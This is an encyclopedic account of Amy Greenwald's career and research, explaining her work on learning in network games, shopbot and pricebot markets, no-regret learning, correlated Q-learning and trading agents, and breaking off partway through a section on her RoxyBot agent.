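# Amy Greenwald: career and research, from New York University and IBM to Brown University

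## Education and doctoral research at New York University, to 1999

Amy Greenwald is an American computer scientist and a professor at Brown University, where she studies agents, programs that make decisions for people or firms. Brown's *Amy Greenwald* page lists her research areas as artificial intelligence, multi-agent systems, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and algorithmic game theory, which combines economists' study of strategy with computation.

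Greenwald earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics from the University of Pennsylvania in 1991, and her research has drawn on both fields since. She went to Oxford on a Thouron scholarship and earned a master's degree in computation in 1992. She earned a second master's degree, in computer science, from Cornell in 1995. According to Brown University, she received her doctorate from New York University (NYU) in 1999.

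Greenwald names one advisor on the title page of her thesis, *Learning to Play Network Games* (1999), the NYU computer scientist Bhubaneswar (Bud) Mishra. Mishra's page at the Mathematics Genealogy Project also lists her among his students, and later biographical listings add Rohit Parikh as joint supervisor. In the acknowledgments, she thanks Mishra for letting her work across disciplines when others warned that this might hurt her search for an academic job. She credits Parikh with proofreading and with ideas for side problems. She also says that every part of her research was inspired by the interdisciplinary expertise of Dean Foster, who worked on the theory of learning in games. Scott Shenker, who studied the internet as a game among its users, gave her what she calls her first big break, an internship at the research center Xerox PARC.

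### Games, equilibrium and networks

A game is a situation in which each player's payoff depends on the choices of all players. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar from the other player if the coins agree and pays a dollar if they differ. Whatever pair of choices they make, one of them would rather have shown the other side. Players can instead use a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If both players show heads half the time, neither can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if mixed strategies are allowed.

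Even when a game has an equilibrium, players need a way to find it. One possible way is for the same players to repeat the game many times, adjusting to what happened before. Greenwald asked what outcome this kind of learning produces in network games. In these games, the players are agents acting for users, the actions are requests for a shared resource (how fast to send data, and by which route), and the payoffs depend on the delays and losses that everyone's requests produce together.

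Classical game theory assumes that players know the game and know each other to be rational. Greenwald gave four reasons why neither holds on a network, so that agents have to learn:

- Information is limited. An agent does not know its own payoff function and cannot observe the other agents, or even how many there are.
- The game changes. Links crash, routes shift, and users come and go without notice.
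- Algorithms do the playing. The rules that control congestion sit inside operating systems and have to work in any situation, which makes it impractical to equip them with detailed prior beliefs about each one.
- Play is asynchronous. There are no common rounds, and because of distance and processor speed some agents may adjust thousands of times as often as others.

In an early abstract for the project, also titled *Learning to Play Network Games*, she planned learning rules that would reach approximate equilibria in a bounded time and "quickly learn to exploit the obvious, while ignoring any subtleties". In the finished thesis, she concluded that rational learning, in which players form beliefs and choose the best reply to them, does not reach Nash equilibrium in these games. Low-rationality learning, in which players try actions and repeat the successful ones, typically does. But when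 such learners also keep adapting to recent events, as a changing network requires, and some update much faster than others, they can settle on an outcome other than Nash equilibrium.

### The Santa Fe bar problem

The first part of the answer is based on a puzzle about a crowded bar, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem* (1994) to study how people reason when no forecast can be right for everyone. Each week 100 people decide independently whether to go to a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if no more than 60 come, and people know only the attendance in past weeks. If everyone expects last week's attendance to repeat, all 100 go after a quiet week, nobody goes the week after that, and the cycle continues forever, so the forecast is wrong every time. Network congestion is the same problem, with a communication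 link in place of the bar and sending data in place of going.

Greenwald set out to show that better forecasting would not help. In her model, staying home is worth 0, and going to the bar is worth α if it has room and α − 1 if it is overcrowded, where α lies between 0 and 1. If a person believes that the bar will have room with probability p, going has an expected value of p − (1 − α). The person should therefore go if p is above p\* = 1 − α and stay home if p is below it, and is indifferent if the two are equal.

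Both of her negative results assume that everyone has the same α, that a belief is a single number (the probability of room), that players are rational, meaning they always choose a best reply to that belief, and that indifferent players toss a fair coin. The first result also assumes that players are *predictive*, meaning the gap between each person's belief and the true probability shrinks to zero over time. Suppose the true probability were above p\* by some fixed margin in infinitely many weeks. Predictive players would eventually believe it was above p\* in those weeks, so they would all go and the bar would certainly be overcrowded, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument works from below, with everyone staying home. So the true probability must converge to p\*.

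In most cases, the probability that the bar has room cannot approach p\*. Each week, some people are certain to go, some are certain to stay away, and the rest toss coins. The sizes of these three groups determine the probability that the bar has room. With finitely many people, this probability can take only finitely many values. If p\* is not one of them, the true probability can never come arbitrarily close to it, and players cannot be both rational and predictive.

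The theorem does have exceptions. If ten people all toss coins and the bar has room for six, the probability of room is 0.828, so α = 0.172 is an exception. The example with 100 people is another at α = 1/2, the value in Greenwald's informal account of the problem. If 60 people surely go, 39 surely stay home and one tosses a coin, the probability of room is exactly 1/2. This requires contrived beliefs about that probability, with the 60 people's beliefs approaching 1/2 from above, the 39 people's approaching it from below, and the last person's equal to exactly 1/2.

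Her second result rules out such arrangements with a stronger assumption. Players are now *strongly predictive*, meaning that their beliefs equal the true probability in all but finitely many weeks. If that probability were p\*, everyone would be indifferent and toss a coin, so attendance would stay near half the population. Greenwald proved that this is inconsistent when capacity is far enough from half. For N people, capacity must be at most N/2 − √(N[1 + ln(1/(1 − α))]) or at least N/2 + √((N/2)[3 + 3 ln(1/α)]). With 100 people and α = 1/2, that means a capacity of at most 36 or at least 66, so the bounds do not cover the original bar, which has room for 60. But the bounds are loose, and the conclusion also holds for that bar, because 100 fair coins show 60 heads or fewer about 98% of the time, far from the 50% that indifference requires.

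In one Nash equilibrium of the bar game, the same 60 people go every week and the other 40 stay home. The 60 enjoy themselves, and any of the 40 who joined them would be the sixty-first and spoil the evening. Greenwald's analysis excludes this outcome because the players' beliefs concern only whether the bar will be overcrowded. If exactly 60 people go each week, it never is. Players with accurate beliefs would then all decide to go, including the 40, because none of them considers the effect of their own arrival. Greenwald justifies this by anonymity: players see only total attendance and cannot separate their own effect from everyone else's. This is a fair assumption for a computer on a large network but less so for a regular at a bar. It also narrows the claim in her abstract, which states the result for network games "without pure strategy Nash equilibria", that is, equilibria without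 randomizing. The bar game has many of these, one for every choice of 60 people.

The theorem depends just as much on the coin being fair, because a coin with the right bias would produce the game's symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone goes with a probability of roughly 0.6. Greenwald replied that people who favor one side are not behaving as if they were indifferent. Game theorists usually allow indifferent players whatever probabilities the equilibrium needs, so her theorem is best read as a claim that rationality alone gives them no reason to choose those probabilities. This put her on one side of an ongoing debate about whether rational learning leads to Nash equilibrium. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had published conditions in 1993 under which it does, while John Nachbar, and Foster with Peyton Young, argued that such conditions seldom hold. Brown University lists a talk on the bar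 problem, joint work with Mishra and Parikh, at the Stony Brook game theory festival in July 1998.

### Regret as a standard for simple learners

If players do not optimize against beliefs, judging how well they learn requires another standard. Greenwald used regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by changing past actions according to some fixed rule while the opponents' actions stayed the same. *External regret* compares the player's total earnings with what the best single action would have earned if played throughout. *Internal regret* compares them with what the player would have earned by replacing one action with another wherever the first was played.

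If the matcher in four rounds of matching pennies plays heads, heads, tails, tails against tails, tails, heads, heads, every round is a mismatch and the score is −4. Playing only heads or only tails would have scored 0, so the external regret is 4. Replacing every heads with tails and every tails with heads would have matched every round and scored +4, so the regret for that exchange is 8, with each of the two replacements contributing 4.

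A learning rule has "no regret" of a given kind if regret per round becomes negligible over time, whatever the opponents do. The external standard can be lenient. In one of Greenwald's examples, a player spends a third of the time on an action that is worse than the alternatives against every possible opponent, yet has no external regret, because switching to any single action for the whole game would lose in other rounds exactly what it gained in those. The player does, however, have internal regret. Foster and Rakesh Vohra had shown that players without internal regret converge to the set of correlated equilibria (joint distributions over actions such that no player gains by departing from the action recommended to it). Greenwald later generalized this link at Brown.

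The rules that meet these standards are short. One, by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, has no external regret. It chooses each action with probability proportional to (1 + β) raised to the total payoff the action would have earned so far, where β sets the speed of learning. Greenwald adapted this and other rules for networks in two ways. *Naive* versions use only the payoff of the action taken, and keep trying every action now and then. *Responsive* versions give more weight to recent payoffs.

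### What the simulated learners did

She first tested such learners on the bar problem. With 100 agents and room for 60, average attendance was 60.04 under Freund and Schapire's rule and 60.51 under a simpler one based on work by Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. When she cut the capacity to 40 after 1,000 weeks and raised it to 80 after 2,000, attendance adjusted, averaging within one person of the new capacity in the second half of each period. Under the simpler rule, every agent ended up attending with a probability between 0.597 and 0.603, very close to the symmetric equilibrium that the fair coin had ruled out.

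Attendance still fluctuated from week to week. Greenwald reports a variance of about 5, but that figure matches the *standard deviation*, 4.9, for 100 agents who each independently attend with 60% probability. The agents had learned the right average attendance but not how to coordinate each week, so the bar would be overcrowded in nearly half of all weeks. With two bars of capacity 60 each, naive agents using Freund and Schapire's rule, set to learn quickly, did settle into stable crowds of about 40 and 60.

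These agents all updated at the same pace. The fourth chapter drops that assumption in experiments that also appear in *Learning in Network Contexts*, by Greenwald, Eric Friedman and Shenker. The paper circulated from Rutgers University, where Friedman worked, as *Learning in Networks Contexts*, and *Games and Economic Behavior* published it in 2001. The three researchers ran six learning rules on a set of small games, the simplest of which shows the effect. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

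| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top is better for the row player whatever the column player does, and the column player's best response to Top is Left. Top–Left is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and the row player gets 1. In the Stackelberg version of the game, the row player moves first and the column player responds after seeing the move. The row player then does better by committing to Bottom, because the column player responds with Right and the row player gets 2.

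Neither player in the simulations could commit in advance, but the row player updated more slowly, once every A rounds, using its average payoff over those rounds. When both players updated every round, all six rules settled on the Nash equilibrium. When the row player was slow enough, all six settled on Bottom–Right. The outcome changed at a value of A between 10 and 100 for the three no-regret rules and between 100 and 1,000 for the others. By the time the slow player evaluates an action, the fast player has already responded to it, so the slow player in effect learns what a leader would know and gains from being slow.

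The effect appeared only when all the network conditions were present together. Greenwald found that agents who could also see what their other actions would have earned stayed at the Nash equilibrium over 95% of the time, even when one was 10,000 times slower. So did agents whose learning was not responsive. But unresponsive learning is a poor choice on a network. When she swapped the payoffs of two actions every 5,000 rounds, unresponsive no-regret learners chose the better action only about half the time, against more than 90% for three of the responsive rules. The effect was also absent in some games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the leader gains nothing by moving first and play stayed at the Nash equilibrium at every speed. Greenwald called the results, which came from simulations of small games, suggestive, and left open which solution concept describes such learners in general.

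In the case closest to a real network, two senders share a link and choose rates from 1 to 12. If the router serves packets in order of arrival, the Nash equilibrium is for the first sender to send at 4 and the second at 8. When the second sender learned slowly enough, the two moved to 2 and 12. By the game's formulas, that raises total congestion from 144 to 196 and cuts the first sender's payoff from 16.4 to 4.2. Under fair queuing, a scheduling method that shields light users from heavy ones, the senders stayed near the Nash equilibrium.

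The thesis therefore challenged a common assumption among researchers who modeled networks as games, that users are rational and the network operates at a Nash equilibrium. Greenwald cited Shenker's own work as an example of this assumption. An engineer who relied on it would have predicted the load on the shared link correctly for one kind of router but very inaccurately for the other. The last research chapter applies the same question to online prices, and grew out of work with Jeffrey Kephart of IBM, Greenwald's mentor in the final year of her doctorate.

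## IBM research on programs that shop and set prices, 1998 to 1999

Greenwald worked at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, in New York State, from the summer of 1998 to December 1999. A later biography calls this a postdoctoral post, but she started it as a student, with Kephart as her mentor. She joined Brown on January 1, 2000, according to Brown CS News' *Amy Greenwald And Seny Kamara Receive Promotions* (2018).

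Kephart's project at IBM studied "information economies", markets in which billions of software agents would buy and sell for people and firms. One kind of agent already existed, the shopbot, which compares sellers' prices for a buyer. BargainFinder, a shopbot for CDs, had been available since 1995. In *Shopbots and Pricebots* (1999), Greenwald and Kephart predicted that sellers would respond with pricebots, agents that set and adjust a seller's prices. They presented the paper at an artificial intelligence conference in August 1999 and expanded it, under the same title, for a book published in 2000. In the longer version, they describe an early pricebot at the online bookseller books.com. When a customer looked up a book, the pricebot checked the price at three larger rivals and undercut the lowest, typically by 1% of the retail price.

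Greenwald and Kephart wanted to know what would happen to prices if shopbots made comparison almost free and sellers responded with pricebots. They started from the economist George Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961), which argued that the same good sells at different prices because searching is costly for buyers. Shopbots remove most of that cost, but in their model the price differences persist as long as some buyers do not compare prices.

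### A market with random buyers and shopbot users

The model is a market in which S sellers offer the same good to many more buyers. Each seller pays c to produce a unit, and each buyer is willing to pay up to v. A fraction wA of the buyers choose a seller at random. The remaining fraction, wB, use a shopbot and buy from the cheapest seller.

If every buyer uses a shopbot, competition drives all prices down to c. If none does, every seller charges v, because a lower price attracts nobody new. With a mixture of buyers, no set of fixed prices is a Nash equilibrium:

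- A seller who is not the cheapest sells only to random buyers, and so should charge v.
- If all sellers charge v, any one of them can win all the shopbot users by charging slightly less.
- If a single seller charges less than v, it can raise its price almost to v and still be the cheapest.
- If several sellers tie for the lowest price, any of them gains by cutting a little further or, if the price is already down to cost, by returning to v.

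There is, however, an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which all sellers draw their prices at random from the same distribution. Let F(p) be the probability that a seller charges p or less. A seller who charges p gets an equal share of the random buyers, wA/S. It also gets the shopbot users if all S − 1 rivals charge more, which has probability (1 − F(p))^(S − 1). For each purchase made anywhere in the market, its expected profit is therefore

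(p − c) × [wA/S + wB × (1 − F(p))^(S − 1)].

Sellers will randomize only if every price they use earns the same expected profit. At the highest price, v, some rival is certain to be cheaper, so the seller earns (wA/S)(v − c) from random buyers alone. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for F(p) gives

F(p) = 1 − [(wA/(wB × S)) × (v − p)/(p − c)]^(1/(S − 1)).

The lowest price that any seller charges is the one at which F(p) reaches zero:

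p\* = c + wA(v − c)/(wA + wB × S).

Greenwald and Kephart's main example has five sellers, each with a cost of 0.5 per unit, and buyers who will pay up to 1. A quarter of the buyers choose a seller at random, and the rest use shopbots. The lowest price a seller charges is then 0.53125. At that price, a seller makes 0.03125 on each sale and gets 80% of purchases, 5% from random buyers and 75% from shopbot users. A seller who charges 1 makes 0.5 on each sale but gets only the 5% from random buyers. Each seller's expected profit is 0.025 at either price. Averaged over the whole price distribution, random buyers pay about 0.77 and shopbot users about 0.58.

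The economist Hal Varian had published a similar derivation of the equilibrium in 1980 to explain why shops hold sales. Greenwald and Kephart added simulations of pricebots to see whether they would reach it.

In the model, whether shopbots help people who do not use them depends on which buyers switch to them. If random buyers switch, prices fall for everyone. In her thesis, Greenwald added a third type of buyer, who compares two sellers, and kept random buyers at 20% of the market. In equilibrium, the sellers' combined profit depends only on the share of random buyers, so the average price across all buyers could not change. As buyers who compared two sellers switched to shopbots, the random buyers and those who still compared two therefore paid more.

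### How the price wars work

One of the simulated pricebots was *myoptimal*, short for "myopically optimal". It uses full information about the buyers and about rivals' current prices, and picks the price that would earn the most if those rivals never reacted. When all five sellers use this rule, prices move in a cycle:

1. Prices start near 1. Each seller that reconsiders its price can win all the shopbot users by going 0.002, the smallest step allowed, below the cheapest rival.
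2. The sellers undercut one another more than 200 times, and prices fall steadily toward 0.53125.
3. Near that level, another cut would earn less than 0.025, which a seller can get by charging 1 and serving only random buyers. The next seller to move therefore jumps back to 1. The others follow, until only the cheapest seller still has a low price.
4. That seller can now raise its price to 0.998 and remain the cheapest, which increases its profit on each sale from about 0.03 to about 0.5. The next seller undercuts it, and the cycle begins again.

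Sellers made an average profit of 0.0515 each during these price wars, about twice the equilibrium value. The five prices stay close together as they fall, so shopbot users pay about 0.77 on average over a cycle, nearly as much as random buyers. Shopbot users lose from the price wars because they would pay only about 0.58 in equilibrium.

### Which pricebots reach the equilibrium

Greenwald and Kephart ran three pricing rules in the same market of 1,000 buyers and five sellers. Each run lasted 100 million steps, enough for each seller to reconsider its price about 2,000 times. If all five sellers had charged 1, each would have earned 0.10.

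| Pricing rule | Information it uses | Resulting prices | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic | The mix of buyers | Random draws from the equilibrium distribution | 0.0255 |
| Myoptimal | The mix of buyers and rivals' current prices | Repeated price wars | 0.0515 |
| Derivative-following | Its own past profits | Mostly close to 1 | 0.0841 |

The derivative follower earns the most, although it uses the least information. It moves its price by a random amount between 0.01 and 0.02, continues in the same direction as long as profit rises, and reverses when profit falls. Two such sellers can start a price war, but it seldom lasts. If one cuts its price but does not undercut the other, its profit falls and it starts raising its price. The other can then profitably raise its price too. Greenwald and Kephart called the result tacit collusion and wrote that it was not illegal,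 since the agents never communicate.

High prices in this accidental cartel depend on every seller keeping the same algorithm, but a seller can earn more by switching. In slides for an August 1999 talk, also titled *Shopbots and Pricebots*, Greenwald and Kephart (1999) used a different mix of buyers: a quarter chose at random, half compared two sellers and a quarter compared all five. Five derivative followers earned 0.0733 each. When a myoptimal seller replaced one of them, it earned 0.1209 and the other four averaged 0.0523. In *Shopbot Economics*, a July 1999 talk by Kephart and Greenwald (1999), a myoptimal seller also did better than its four game-theoretic competitors, earning 0.0338 to their 0.0229.

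With their IBM colleague Gerald Tesauro, they also tried Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run payoff of each action. In the August talk's example with two sellers, Q-learning pricebots abandoned price wars early and earned 0.125 and 0.117, compared with 0.089 each for two myoptimal sellers. In *Strategic Pricebot Dynamics*, Greenwald, Kephart and Tesauro concluded that Q-learning outperformed the other rules because it accounted for the later consequences of a price, but that their version was too demanding to run in practice.

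None of these adaptive rules settled on the equilibrium, so Greenwald tried the no-regret algorithms from her thesis, this time with two sellers choosing among 100 prices. Sellers using Freund and Schapire's rule, which has no external regret, went through ever longer price cycles. When the rule gave more weight to recent profits, the cycles stayed short, and the frequency of each price over time came close to the equilibrium distribution. A rule by Foster and Vohra with no internal regret matched that distribution closely, whether shopbot users made up 10% or 90% of buyers. Convergence to a Nash equilibrium was an experimental finding, because theory guaranteed convergence only to the larger set of correlated equilibria.

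That finding has two limits. Both algorithms require information about what the seller would have earned at every price it did not charge, and Greenwald and Kephart had not yet tested versions without it. They also used two sellers because five converged less readily. In the five-seller market, sellers earn less at the equilibrium than in price wars or under tacit collusion.

### Faster pricing and the price of information

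In a price war, the faster seller gains, whereas the slower learner sometimes gained in the thesis's network games. When one of five myoptimal sellers reconsidered its price five times as often as the rest, it earned 0.1111 and the others 0.0351, because it undercut them far more often than they undercut it. Greenwald and Kephart expected this advantage to start an arms race that would make human price setters too slow.

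Pricebots would need rivals' latest prices, and the obvious source was a shopbot. Greenwald and Kephart imagined Amazon sending a shopbot about 2 million queries every ten minutes, one for each title it carried, and then charging one cent less than the lowest price returned. The shopbot would have to pass all those queries on to Amazon's competitors. Advertising could not pay for this traffic, because programs do not respond to advertisements. Greenwald and Kephart therefore predicted that shopbots would start charging for price information and that sellers would in turn charge shopbots. They saw the alternative as a "meltdown" from overload.

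In a later paper, they let buyers decide how many prices to compare and let the shopbot set its own fees. Earlier economists had shown that if each extra price quote costs the same, buyers end up comparing only one or two sellers. In *Shopbot Economics*, Kephart and Greenwald (2001) found more varied behavior when each extra quote cost less than the one before, or when some buyers never compared prices. In the July 1999 talk, for example, they had 4% of buyers choose sellers at random, and the other 96% ended up comparing four of the five sellers.

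A shopbot without competitors could take a large part of the market's gains. One simulation had five sellers, each with a cost of 0, and buyers who valued the product at 1. The shopbot first charged a fixed amount per quote, then switched to an adaptive schedule in which each extra quote cost less than the one before. Its profit rose from about 0.325 to 0.417 per purchase. The sellers' combined profit also rose, from 0.218 to 0.249, while the buyers' gain fell from 0.457 to 0.333. Kephart and Greenwald called these results illustrative and expected competition between shopbots to greatly reduce a shopbot's power to take such gains.

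The model leaves out much of what matters to real shoppers, since all sellers offer the same good and their reputations play no role. The 2001 paper cites evidence from Erik Brynjolfsson and Michael Smith that brand and loyalty can lead people to choose a more expensive seller even when they use a shopbot. Kephart and Greenwald also acknowledged the theoretical argument by Ed Hopkins and Robert Seymour that the symmetric mixed equilibrium is unstable when sellers adjust their prices over time. They replied that software sellers could compute the distribution and draw prices from it. But sellers in their own simulations had little reason to do so, since the game-theoretic pricing rule earned the least of the three.

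The lack of an equilibrium in fixed prices also depends on sellers being able to make small price changes. If the main example has two sellers and only three possible prices (0.5, 0.75 and 1), both can charge 0.75 and neither gains by changing its price. Such equilibria disappear once there are ten or more evenly spaced prices.

### The IBM award

The longer *Shopbots and Pricebots* won an IBM award as one of the three best papers that IBM researchers published in 2000, according to Tarbox's report for Brown, *Paper by Amy Greenwald Receives IBM Award* (2001). The later biography shortens this to "Best Paper at IBM Research".

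IBM credited the paper with coining the word "pricebots" and predicted that it would become a seminal work. IBM's announcement also said that pricebots become profitable for sellers once a rather small fraction of buyers use shopbots. The paper does not calculate that fraction. Its closest figure, 10.7% of buyers in a market with five sellers, is the point above which equilibrium prices begin to cluster at the top and bottom of their range.

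## Learning algorithms and trading agents at Brown, 2000 to 2017

Greenwald started at Brown as an assistant professor. She became an associate professor with tenure on July 1, 2008, as Brown CS announced in *Hughes and Laidlaw Promoted to Professor* (2008).

In March 2002, the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Greenwald a five-year CAREER grant, its most prestigious award for new faculty, for a project on "computational social choice theory". *Amy Greenwald receives CAREER award* (Tarbox, 2002) quotes her proposal to design mechanisms (rules for reaching a collective outcome) for agents with limited reasoning power and, conversely, to design such agents for given mechanisms. Brown CS's *Research Funding* page puts the grant at $375,000 and lists the projects it supported: no-regret learning, reinforcement learning in Markov games, and two divisions of the Trading Agent Competition.

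The National Science Foundation (NSF) picks its nominees for the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE) from CAREER recipients. Greenwald received a 2002 PECASE, which is sometimes dated 2004 because the White House presented that year's awards to 57 researchers on May 4, 2004. In its announcement, *President Bush Names 20 Promising, Young Scientists and Engineers to Receive Awards* (2004), NSF cited her theory of how software agents can make decisions under uncertainty, for example in online auctions. It also credited her with recruiting young women into computer science and advising a summer program for ninth-graders.

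In 2006 she won a Sloan Research Fellowship, worth $45,000 over two years, for her work on agents. Brown CS's *Amy Greenwald Receives Sloan Research Fellowship* (2006) highlights her research on auctions that run at the same time or one after another. In 2009 she received a career development award from Brown. She planned to use it to build collaborations with the electronic commerce labs at Yahoo and Microsoft, according to Tarbox's *Amy Greenwald Receives Career Development Award from Brown University* (2009). While at Brown, she has also held visiting posts at Microsoft Research and at two institutions in the Netherlands, the Erasmus Research Institute of Management and the Amsterdam Center for Mathematics and Computer Science.

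### A general theorem about regret

At Brown, Greenwald first returned to a question from her thesis about where play ends up when every player uses a no-regret rule. *On No-Regret Learning, Fictitious Play, and Nash Equilibrium* (2001), by Jafari, Greenwald and colleagues, compared no-regret learning with fictitious play, an older procedure in which each player chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the opponents' past actions. Under both, play converged to Nash equilibrium in some classes of games, including those in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but went through ever longer cycles in a game devised by Lloyd Shapley.

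Amir Jafari, a mathematics student at Brown, then worked with her on a more general answer. *A General Class of No-Regret Learning Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria* (Greenwald and Jafari, 2003) treats external and internal regret as two cases of one definition. Let Φ be a set of rules, where each rule φ assigns a replacement φ(a) to every action a. If a player chooses a and the opponents choose b, the player's regret for φ in that round is u(φ(a), b) − u(a, b), where u is the player's payoff. A learning algorithm has no Φ-regret if, for every rule in Φ, average regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the opponents do.

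- If Φ contains the constant rules, which replace every action with the same one, Φ-regret is external regret.
- If Φ contains the replacement rules, which change one action into another and leave the rest alone, Φ-regret is internal regret.

The link to equilibrium comes from rewriting the average. Let z(a, b) be the fraction of rounds in which the player chose a and the opponents chose b. The player's average regret for φ is then

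Σ z(a, b) × [u(φ(a), b) − u(a, b)], summed over all a and b.

Suppose a mediator draws joint actions from z and privately recommends to each player their part. The same sum is then a player's expected gain from applying φ to the recommendations instead of following them. Greenwald and Jafari called z a Φ-equilibrium if no player can expect to gain from any rule in their set. If every player's Φ-regret vanishes, the record of play therefore approaches the set of Φ-equilibria, though it may keep moving within that set.

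Replacement rules give the set of correlated equilibria, as Foster and Vohra had found. Constant rules give a larger set, now usually called coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by committing to a single action before hearing the recommendation.

Showing that algorithms without Φ-regret exist takes more work. One method keeps a running total of regret for each rule and weights the rules with positive totals in proportion to those totals. It then picks a mixed strategy that the weighted average of those rules leaves unchanged. The weighted regrets for the next round cancel in expectation, whatever the opponents do, so total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. With constant rules, the method plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret.

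Enlarging Φ beyond the replacement rules does not strengthen the guarantee. The regret for any rule is the sum of the regrets for the separate replacements it makes. Exchanging heads and tails in matching pennies, for example, combines replacing heads with tails and replacing tails with heads. A player without internal regret therefore has no regret for any other rule of this kind. The theorem cannot guarantee a tighter outcome than correlated equilibrium, so it does not explain why some of Greenwald's pricebots had reached a Nash equilibrium.

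### Correlated Q-learning

The payoffs in a repeated game are the same every round, while in a Markov game the players' actions also determine the next state, and with it the game they face next. A single agent can handle changing states with Q-learning, the method Greenwald had used for pricebots. If action a in state s earns r and leads to state s′, the agent moves its estimate Q(s, a) toward r + γV(s′), where γ discounts later payoffs and V(s′) is the estimated value of the best action in s′.

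With several agents, the best action depends on what the others do. Michael Littman had solved the zero-sum case in 1994 by using each player's best guaranteed payoff as V. In 1998, Junling Hu and Michael Wellman used the payoffs from a Nash equilibrium instead. Greenwald and Keith Hall proposed correlated equilibrium in *Correlated Q-Learning* (2003). In their method, each agent i keeps an estimate for every *joint* action and updates it as follows:

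1. At the new state s′, the agents treat their estimates as the payoffs of a game played once.
2. They find a correlated equilibrium σ of that game.
3. They set Vi(s′) to agent i's expected payoff under σ, which is Σ σ(a) × Qi(s′, a) over all joint actions a.
4. They move Qi(s, a) part of the way toward ri + γVi(s′).

A linear program can find a correlated equilibrium efficiently, but no one knows a comparably fast general method for finding Nash equilibria. A game may have many correlated equilibria, so the agents need a common way to pick one. Greenwald and Hall tried four criteria, including the highest total payoff and the highest payoff for the worst-off agent.

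They tested correlated Q-learning on small games. In the grid games, two agents move at the same time toward goals on a board, and if both try to enter the same ordinary square, neither moves and both are penalized. They also used a two-player soccer game that Littman had introduced, in which a predictable player is easy to block. Correlated Q-learning converged to equilibrium policies in these games. In soccer it learned the same values as Littman's method, while ordinary Q-learning, which looks for one best action in each state, did not converge.

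These results were experimental. Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) proved in a longer version, *Correlated Q-Learning*, that certain variants converge in two special classes of Markov games: zero-sum games and common-interest games, in which all players want the same thing.

### Why the method fails in general

The same year, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) showed in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* that no such guarantee holds for Markov games in general. They studied value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from known payoffs. Q-learning approximates this process from experience. They proved that the existing multiagent versions of value iteration cannot always find a *stationary* equilibrium, in which each player's action probabilities depend only on the current state.

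A game with two states shows the problem. Only one player has a choice in each state, and a payoff one step later is worth three quarters as much.

| State | Who chooses | Choice | Next state | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | Keep | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Player 1 | Send | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Keep | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Send | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If player 1 always sends, player 2 does better by sending. Player 1 then prefers to keep, which makes player 2 prefer to keep, and player 1 goes back to sending. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

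At that equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to the player who chooses. These values make player 1 indifferent, but they do not determine the required probability of 2/3. If player 2 gets 1/4 instead of 0 in the two rows where the table shows 0, the value of every action stays the same, yet player 1 must now send with probability 1/2. A method that computes its policy from these values alone therefore cannot be right in both games. Correlation does not help, because only one player chooses at a time. Greenwald had met a similar difficulty with indifferent players in the bar problem.

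Value iteration never settles on fixed choices in this game. Zinkevich and colleagues proposed interpreting its output as a *cyclic equilibrium*, a repeating sequence of policies that no player can gain by departing from. They proved that value iteration finds cyclic equilibria in a class of games where it fails to find stationary ones. In experiments, it also found them in nearly all of the Markov games they generated at random. A drawback is that the agents have to stay synchronized on their place in the cycle.

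Greenwald later worked on a version for agents who can make binding agreements and pay one another. In *Coco-Q* (2013), Eric Sodomka, Elizabeth Hilliard, Littman and Greenwald proved that their learning rule converges for two players under those conditions.

### The Trading Agent Competition

This work dealt with small, fully specified games, but Greenwald also built agents for a market too complicated to solve. The Trading Agent Competition began in Boston in 2000 with 16 entrants from six countries, and she entered successive versions of an agent called RoxyBot from the start.

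Greenwald, Lee and Naroditskiy (2009), in *RoxyBot-06*, describe the competition's travel game. Eight agents each have nine minutes to arrange trips for eight clients within a five-day period. An agent knows the preferences of its own clients but not of the other 56. Its score is the value of the trips to its clients minus what it spends, and it has to buy in 28 separate markets:

- **Flights (8 markets).** An airline posts prices, which start between 250 and 400 and change every ten seconds. They tend to rise, but some fall.
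- **Hotels (8 markets).** There is an auction for each of two hotels on each of four nights. The 16 highest bids win rooms, and all winners pay the 16th-highest bid. One auction, chosen at random, closes each minute. Agents can neither withdraw bids nor resell rooms.
- **Entertainment (12 markets).** Agents start with some tickets and trade them with one another.

A flight is useless to a client without a hotel room for every night of the stay, so an agent that bids for each item separately can pay for an incomplete trip. Other goods are substitutes, since a client cannot go to a baseball game and a concert at the same time. In *Bid Determination in Simultaneous Auctions*, Greenwald and Boyan (2005) pointed out that eBay shoppers face the same problem when they want a camera with a matching flash and tripod, or either of two similar cameras.

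### How RoxyBot bid

RoxyBot came second in 2000. That version predicted a single price for each good, worked out the best purchases at those prices, and bid each good's marginal value, the most it was worth paying given the predicted prices of the others. This works well if the predictions are exact, but it doesn't account for uncertainty.

Suppose a client needs two hotel nights, which are worth 100 together and nothing apart. The first night will cost 50. The second will cost either 10 or 80, with equal probability, for an average of 45. The pair costs 95 at average prices, so it is worth buying. An agent that bids its marginal values at those prices bids 100 − 45 = 55 for the first night and 100 − 50 = 50 for the second. If the second night costs 10, the agent wins both and makes 40. If it costs 80, the agent wins only the first and loses 50. The agent therefore loses 5 on average.

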